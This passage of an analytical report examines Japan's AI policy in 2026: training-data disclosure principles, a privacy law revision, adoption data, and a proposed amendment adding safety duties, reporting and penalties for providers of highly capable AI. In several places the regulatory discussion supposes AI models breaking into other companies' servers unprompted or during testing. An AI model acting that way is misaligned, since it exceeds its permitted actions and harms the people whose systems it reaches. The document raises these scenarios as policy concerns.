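The government could have made both requests without a new law, but the Act gave ministers a statute to cite and made one office responsible for following up.

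### The training-data principles

Copyright had been among the most common complaints in the public consultation before the Act. The government's answer came on 18 August 2026, when an expert panel on intellectual property approved a draft set of principles for generative AI companies, to apply from the autumn. There are three:

- publish an outline of how the company trains its models and on what data, including the programs it uses to collect material from the internet;
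- answer rights holders who are preparing legal proceedings and ask whether particular works are in the training data;
- answer users who want to check where a generated work came from, under certain conditions.

Companies should also avoid collecting data from pirate sites. To make an inquiry, a rights holder would give the company a link to the page where the work appears. None of the principles forces a company to reveal sensitive information.

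The principles cover companies that develop or provide generative AI, including overseas operators that serve Japan, according to The Japan Times in *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). Masayuki Watanabe, a lawyer at the firm Miyake, explains in *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード* (2026) that they do not cover companies that only use AI internally or contractors that only build systems to order. But a software company that adapts a general-purpose model for an industry such as insurance and sells the result may well be covered.

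The method is "comply or explain", which Japan already uses in corporate governance. A company that accepts the principles announces this on its website and notifies the government. For each principle, it either complies or explains why it does not. The government publishes a list of the companies that have accepted, with links to their disclosures. Watanabe expects customers and business partners to check the list, and advises companies that they cannot simply ignore the principles. A company that has no system for answering inquiries must say when it will have one.

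The Japan Association of New Economy had asked about this in its January 2026 comments on an earlier draft, because it was unclear what would count as an adequate explanation. It also asked which article of the Act the principles were based on, which was a fair question because the document invokes the Act's purpose.

The Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, called the principles toothless in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026). It objected that they have no legal force or penalties, reflect what the companies wanted, and neglect the protection of rights holders.

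This objection seems largely right to me as a description of the mechanism, though the principles do have some value.

 

In corporate governance, investors who dislike an explanation can sell their shares or vote against the board, but an illustrator whose drawings are in a training set has no comparable leverage. A company that never accepts the principles has nothing to explain and doesn't appear on the list. Even a clear answer may not help much, because Japanese copyright law generally allows training on copyrighted works without permission unless it unreasonably harms the copyright holder. But a rights holder who has a case needs evidence that the developer used the work, and a company that follows the principles would have to provide it.

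### Binding law on personal data

The government relied on binding law for personal data. On 10 July 2026 the Diet enacted a revision of the privacy law that loosened the rules for AI developers and added a financial penalty for abuse.

Under the revised law, businesses can collect and share personal data without people's consent if they use it solely for statistical analysis or AI development. The exemption includes sensitive data such as medical history, race and criminal records, which some opposition parties had wanted to exclude. Those who obtain or use data illegally will have to pay an amount equal to their profit from it, but only in serious cases affecting more than 1,000 people. This limit reflects business concerns about discouraging legitimate use, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The revision takes effect within two years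 of promulgation, so it has not yet been enforced.

Opposition parties called the penalty too weak, and a simple calculation supports their view. If a company caught using data illegally only has to hand over the profit, it can expect to gain from breaking the law unless it is certain to be caught. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, it keeps three quarters of the profit on average. Damage to its reputation and other penalties in the privacy law may still deter it.

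Even if the penalty is weak, it shows that the government was willing to use hard law while promoting AI. A developer can lose the profits it makes from misusing medical records, but it risks only its place on a list if it refuses to say whether it trained on a novelist's books.

### Did more people use AI?

The Act's main aim was wider use of AI, but most official figures are too old to show whether it has worked. The communications ministry's survey found that the share of people in Japan who had used generative AI almost tripled before the country had an AI law, from 9.1 percent in 2023 to 26.7 percent in 2024. The share of companies using it at work rose from 46.8 to 55.2 percent over the same period. The gap with the United States in personal use still widened, from 37 to 42 percentage points.

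The most recent figure in the Cabinet Office's July 2026 slides is Microsoft's estimate that 22.5 percent of people in Japan used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. This put Japan 48th in the world, but its growth since the first half of 2025 was the third fastest. The estimate isn't comparable with the ministry's survey. For China, Microsoft estimated 16.4 percent, while the ministry had found 81.2 percent.

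Use also varies widely between industries. A July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers found that 46.8 percent in information and communications worked for employers using or testing generative AI, compared with 17.7 percent in construction, 12.4 percent in transport and logistics, and 8.9 percent in health and social care, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). Several of the industries with the worst labour shortages were using it least. The survey predates the Act's full entry into force, so it provides a baseline. In the autumn of 2026, the government was still deciding how to measure the Basic Plan's progress.

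Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi M. Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo assessed the strategy in a 2026 review for the journal *Risk Sciences*. According to *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, KeAi Publishing's summary of the review, personal use rose sharply after the Act passed, and the share of firms trying AI approached international levels. But the gap in deployment between large and small firms did not narrow, and Japanese companies still rated their own digital transformation near the bottom of the scale. Wang argues that promotion makes AI cheaper to try but does not give small firms the money, technical staff or managerial authority to replace old systems and redesign their work.

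The team's cross-national surveys also found that Japanese respondents scored among the highest on tests of AI knowledge but had the least confidence in their own understanding. This may help explain why 38.6 percent of non-users in the ministry's 2024 survey said they did not know how to use generative AI. If so, practice using AI may help them more than lessons about how it works.

None of this shows that the Act caused the increase. Use was already growing quickly, and there is no similar country without such a law to compare Japan with. The products also improved, and the Cabinet Office linked the recent growth to language models' much better performance in Japanese. The government can take more direct credit for GENAI, since it gave the tool to its own employees, but it could have done that without a statute.

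Wang and Yokoyama think voluntary guidelines can constrain companies in Japan. They point to the tradition of administrative guidance, companies' concern for compliance and reputation, and close ties between ministries and organised business. The Grok case suggests that such guidelines constrain foreign companies less, since X had not answered the Cabinet Office when the minister spoke.

The researchers also warn that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare but severe events, and that a law built around promotion may make it harder to introduce regulation later. High compliance is reassuring when harm comes from many small failures, but much less so when a single developer could cause a disaster, because that developer may be the one that ignores the guidelines.

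## The proposal to add duties and penalties, October to December 2026

The government reopened the question of penalties in October 2026, thirteen months after the Act came fully into force. Cyberattacks were the main concern. *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, in the Japan Herald, reports that officials drafting the second AI Basic Plan in June already had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. In October the Chief Cabinet Secretary called for a review of AI-related law because of the risks from high-performance models, according to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), on the technology site Paktechstan.

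A new working group under the government's expert panel on AI strategy took on the review. Its task was to consider how the law should address highly capable AI that seriously endangers lives through misuse or unexpected behavior. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) lists seven members. George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the group, which also includes the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Other members are Naoto Ikegai, who had asked for a code of conduct for foundation-model developers in September 2025, and Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, two of the lawyers behind the binding draft of February 2024.

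### The trouble with Article 16

At the first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the group that it was no longer enough to argue over whether to tighten or loosen regulation. The minutes summarise members' views without naming them. One view was that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another was that the article presupposes an actual infringement of someone's rights, so officials may be unable to use it to request a report when harm is only likely. Sector laws did not fill this gap, because they mostly govern use and leave the development and testing of models without rules.

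In its 18 November draft, the group added that the state had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated, as 日本時事新聞 reported. The draft doesn't identify the companies or the inquiries. X may be one of the companies, since it had not answered the Cabinet Office's questions about Grok by mid-January, but the group did not confirm this.

The panels behind the Act had expected a statutory duty to cooperate to have some effect on companies wherever they were based, but at least some companies ignored it. It is unclear how common this is, because the group did not say how many companies officials had approached or how many had replied. The government also did not disclose the companies' names, although it cited their refusals as a reason for a new law.

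The proposed law might not have helped with these refusals, because it would cover only the most capable AI and a few severe risks. If the companies had refused to answer questions about deepfakes or hiring software, for example, officials would still have had to rely on voluntary cooperation.

### Which AI the group wanted to regulate

Prime Minister Takaichi told a French-hosted conference on AI security on 9 November that Japan was reviewing the Act and related rules. Two days later, at the working group's second meeting, officials presented a grid that separates AI systems above a certain level of capability from all others, and specified risks from all other risks. They saw a strong need for hard law only where highly capable AI poses a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three boxes. The new rules would not cover a highly capable chatbot that gives biased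 advice on hiring, or a small model that helps someone write a crude computer virus, although the criminal code would still apply to the person who wrote the virus.

The specified risks in the 18 November draft have become more prominent since the Act passed. They include the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. The group thought it inappropriate to deal with all AI risks in one general law, or to regulate AI development and use in themselves. It saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI.

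Officials gave priority to companies that provide AI as a service, because no existing law dealt with their part in these risks. The criminal code and sector laws already cover much of what users do.

This answers many of the objections from 2025, which were mostly to broad regulation. It leaves open where to set the capability threshold. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, while the laws of California and some other American states cover models above 10²⁶, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed only the EU's threshold.

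One member argued that training compute would fall over time and that Japan would also need to measure capability. If developers can build an equally dangerous model with less compute each year, a fixed threshold will miss more of the models it was meant to cover. Another member warned that companies will hold back if they cannot tell whether a law covers them. A developer can estimate compute before training but can test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks only once the model exists, so a threshold based on capability would be more accurate but less predictable.

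### What the companies asked for

On 11 November the group heard from Anthropic, Google, NTT, OpenAI, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and SoftBank's model developer SB Intuitions. The Cabinet Office withheld the submissions from Sakana AI and OpenAI. The submissions from Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions show considerable disagreement, according to 日本時事新聞.

Anthropic called voluntary efforts by AI developers insufficient. It supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It named incident reports and six-monthly risk reports as suitable legal duties. It also wanted one model evaluation and one report to be accepted in several countries, and suggested that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process should count towards any duty in Japanese law.

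Anthropic, a likely target of the law, asked for binding rules. This undercuts the idea that all leading developers would see penalties as a reason to avoid Japan. But Anthropic's position also serves its own interest, because a developer that already prepares such reports for other governments would have little extra work, while the rules would bind competitors that do less.

Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed any duties that a developer must meet before releasing a model. If Japan wanted incident reports, Google thought Japan should align them with existing reports on cyber incidents and limit them to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. Google also asked for safety standards to apply to all companies, regardless of their size, their country of origin or whether they publish their model weights.

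Limiting reports to actual damage would recreate one of the weaknesses members saw in Article 16. The group's 18 November draft goes further than Google wanted by calling for the state to be able to gather information quickly when serious harm has occurred or is likely.

SB Intuitions asked the government to request only the information it needs and to protect trade secrets. It was also concerned that rules that did not reach services and servers abroad would burden only companies in Japan. SoftBank had made much the same point in the consultation before the Act, and members of the working group shared the concern.

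### Why the penalties are "indirect"

The group held its third meeting, on 18 November, by circulating documents. The draft had five elements:

- a duty on providers to take safety measures;
- reports to the state, both after serious harm and whenever the state asks for one;
- state powers to issue recommendations and orders;
- penalties for breaching a reporting duty or an order;
- a larger role for AISI.

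The group described the penalties as indirect, because failing to take safety measures would not itself be an offence. If a developer released a model that readily explains how to break into a power company's network, the state could punish it only for withholding a report that the government had demanded or for refusing to fix the problem when told to, whereas a direct penalty would cover the missing safeguards themselves. A week earlier, Kyodo had described the aim as being able to act against malicious companies that refuse to talk, according to *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (IT Home, 2026).

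This design avoids the panels' 2025 objection that a rule with penalties must define precisely what it covers. An order can specify exactly what one company must do and by when, which makes it fairly easy to establish whether the company complied.

The law would do little to punish carelessness before the government steps in. A developer that ignores safety, contributes to a disaster and then cooperates fully would face no penalty under these provisions, though it might still face claims under other laws. The February 2024 draft was stricter because it penalized breaches of the duties themselves. At the October meeting, the working group discussed emergency orders and direct penalties for cases involving public safety, but it chose indirect penalties in its November draft.

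### The outline of 27 November

The group presented the 2026 amendment outline at its meeting on 27 November. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) describes it as strengthening the state's authority, adding penalties and obliging providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Kyodo's account, which IT Home relayed in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), covers the scope of the law and the order in which the government would act. Faisal gives the fullest description but seldom cites sources, so the details on designation, inspection and naming are less certain than the rest. Taken together, the reports describe the following process:

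1. **Designation.** The government designates "specified service providers" according to how many users they have and how capable their AI is. Foreign companies are included, and companies or people who merely use AI are not.
2. **Safety measures.** A designated provider has to make its AI refuse to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and prevent it from doing things like breaking into other companies' servers unprompted. If its AI has offensive cyber capabilities, the provider also has duties to verify users.
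3. **Reporting.** The provider reports serious incidents to the government, and officials pass the gravest threats on to the Prime Minister. False reports carry a penalty.
4. **Assessment.** AISI evaluates the AI's performance and judges whether the safeguards are adequate. Officials can inspect the company's premises if the safeguards appear to fall short.
5. **Recommendation.** If the government finds the measures insufficient, it first recommends improvements.
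6. **Order.** If the company ignores the recommendation, the government can order it to comply.
7. **Penalty.** A company that still refuses faces punishment. The government can also publish the names of companies that ignore a recommendation or an order.

AISI's larger role may be one of the most important changes. Its evaluations currently have no direct legal consequences for a developer. Under the outline, a poor result could lead to a recommendation and eventually to an order, so companies would have more reason to dispute AISI's methods. AISI would need enough staff to defend its findings as well as to test the models.

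Naming would probably have a firmer legal basis than under the present Act, since the outline would turn publication into a recognised consequence.

### Gaps in the coverage

The group considered it reasonable to take account of how widely people in Japan use a service, partly so that foreign providers can recognise that the law applies to them. This gives them fair notice, but usage in Japan is an imperfect guide to danger, because a criminal abroad can attack a Japanese hospital with a model that hardly anyone in Japan uses.

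The rules would also apply to providers of services, although members complained in October that nothing covers development and testing. If a model broke into a company's servers during a test, before its developer had offered it to anyone, it is unclear whether the developer would have to report the incident. A developer that the government had already designated because of an earlier model might have to, but a new developer might not.

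Members also raised the difficulty of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers are sometimes unknown, so officials would have nobody to send an order to. Even a known developer that obeys an order cannot recall copies already downloaded, a problem the Cabinet Office had already met with deepfake programs. The law could still cover a company that runs an open-weight model as a service. Faisal lists the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its main models, among the companies likely to fall within scope.

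The group wanted to be cautious about imposing duties on businesses that build another company's AI into their own products. It saw little reason to impose the same duties on them if the original provider had already taken the safety measures. It also proposed considering an exemption for AI whose specifications make it low-risk, such as systems for one narrow purpose.

The government has not decided what level of capability or how many users would trigger designation. According to Faisal, it plans to submit the bill during the 2027 ordinary Diet session, which usually opens in mid-January.

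### Would the penalties matter to a large foreign developer?

Faisal reports a maximum fine of 100 million yen, about $628,000, for businesses that disobey an order, and up to a year in prison for individuals. Neither Jiji nor Kyodo gives amounts in its report on the outline, so these figures need confirmation. They are plausible because they match the existing penalties for defying an order from Japan's privacy regulator. The table compares them with the maximum penalties a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion would face in the EU and under the American state laws the working group looked at.

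| | Which models | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2026 amendment outline | Threshold undecided | 100 million yen, according to Faisal | 33 minutes |
| California and some other US states | 10²⁶ FLOP or more | $1 million | 53 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP or more, by presumption | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

A fine of this size would be too small to change such a company's behaviour on financial grounds alone. Even if the government could impose it every month, the yearly total would be about $7.5 million, less than 0.1 percent of revenue. Delaying a major release by a day could easily cost more. For a Japanese start-up with sales of 1 billion yen a year, the same fine would equal a tenth of revenue. It would therefore do the most harm to the domestic companies that the government wants to promote, if their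 models ever became capable enough for designation.

The American comparison suggests that low maximum penalties are not unique to Japan. Large developers may comply with laws like California's, and could comply with Japan's, for reasons other than the fine, such as the risk of lawsuits, their reputation with customers and the wish to avoid stricter rules.

The threat of prison may be more effective, but mainly against companies with staff in Japan. Anthropic and OpenAI both have Japanese subsidiaries, and the head of a Tokyo office would presumably not want to defy an order. Executives in San Francisco or Hangzhou have much less reason to worry. If a developer has no staff or assets in Japan, the government would struggle to enforce even the fine.

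Being named by the government for ignoring a safety order could cost a developer more than the fine. Japanese banks, manufacturers and ministries are cautious buyers, and some would hesitate to renew a contract with a named supplier. Losing one large contract could cost more than 100 million yen. Naming is less effective against the developer of a free chatbot, whose users may not notice or care.

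Inspections would probably add little if the company's Tokyo office only handles sales and the engineers and servers are elsewhere. Officials could learn more by demanding test results and having AISI test the model. The penalty for false reports is useful here because the state would otherwise have to take many of the company's answers on trust.

The available accounts mention corrective orders but not whether the government could use one to suspend a service. If it could, the size of the fine would matter less. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent of it from Japan, makes about $820,000 a day there, so a one-day suspension would cost it more than the maximum fine. But the government would be reluctant to suspend a service that Japanese companies and public employees had come to rely on.

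### Removing other rules at the same time

While the working group was discussing new duties, other parts of the government were looking for rules to remove. The AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council met for the first time on 22 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026), its experts asked for, among other things, clarity about who is bound by a contract an AI agent concludes and money to help local governments adopt AI.

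On 24 November, a related expert panel considered whether AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and how much of it. The panel also considered who is liable when an AI agent makes a deal, such as an order that exceeds the customer's budget. It planned to set out its basic approach by the end of the year, 日本時事新聞 reported. The Regulatory Reform Promotion Council is separately discussing rules that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles and aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

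By 5 December the government was planning to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to make way for AI, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*. The scale of this review makes it hard to see the proposed penalties as a turn away from promoting AI. The review and the penalties mostly address different problems, since a rule that reserves a job for licensed professionals does not stop a model from helping with a cyberattack. They overlap on AI agents. If the reforms let agents sign contracts and take over professional work, an agent that behaves unexpectedly can do more damage, so the safety duties on its provider become more important.
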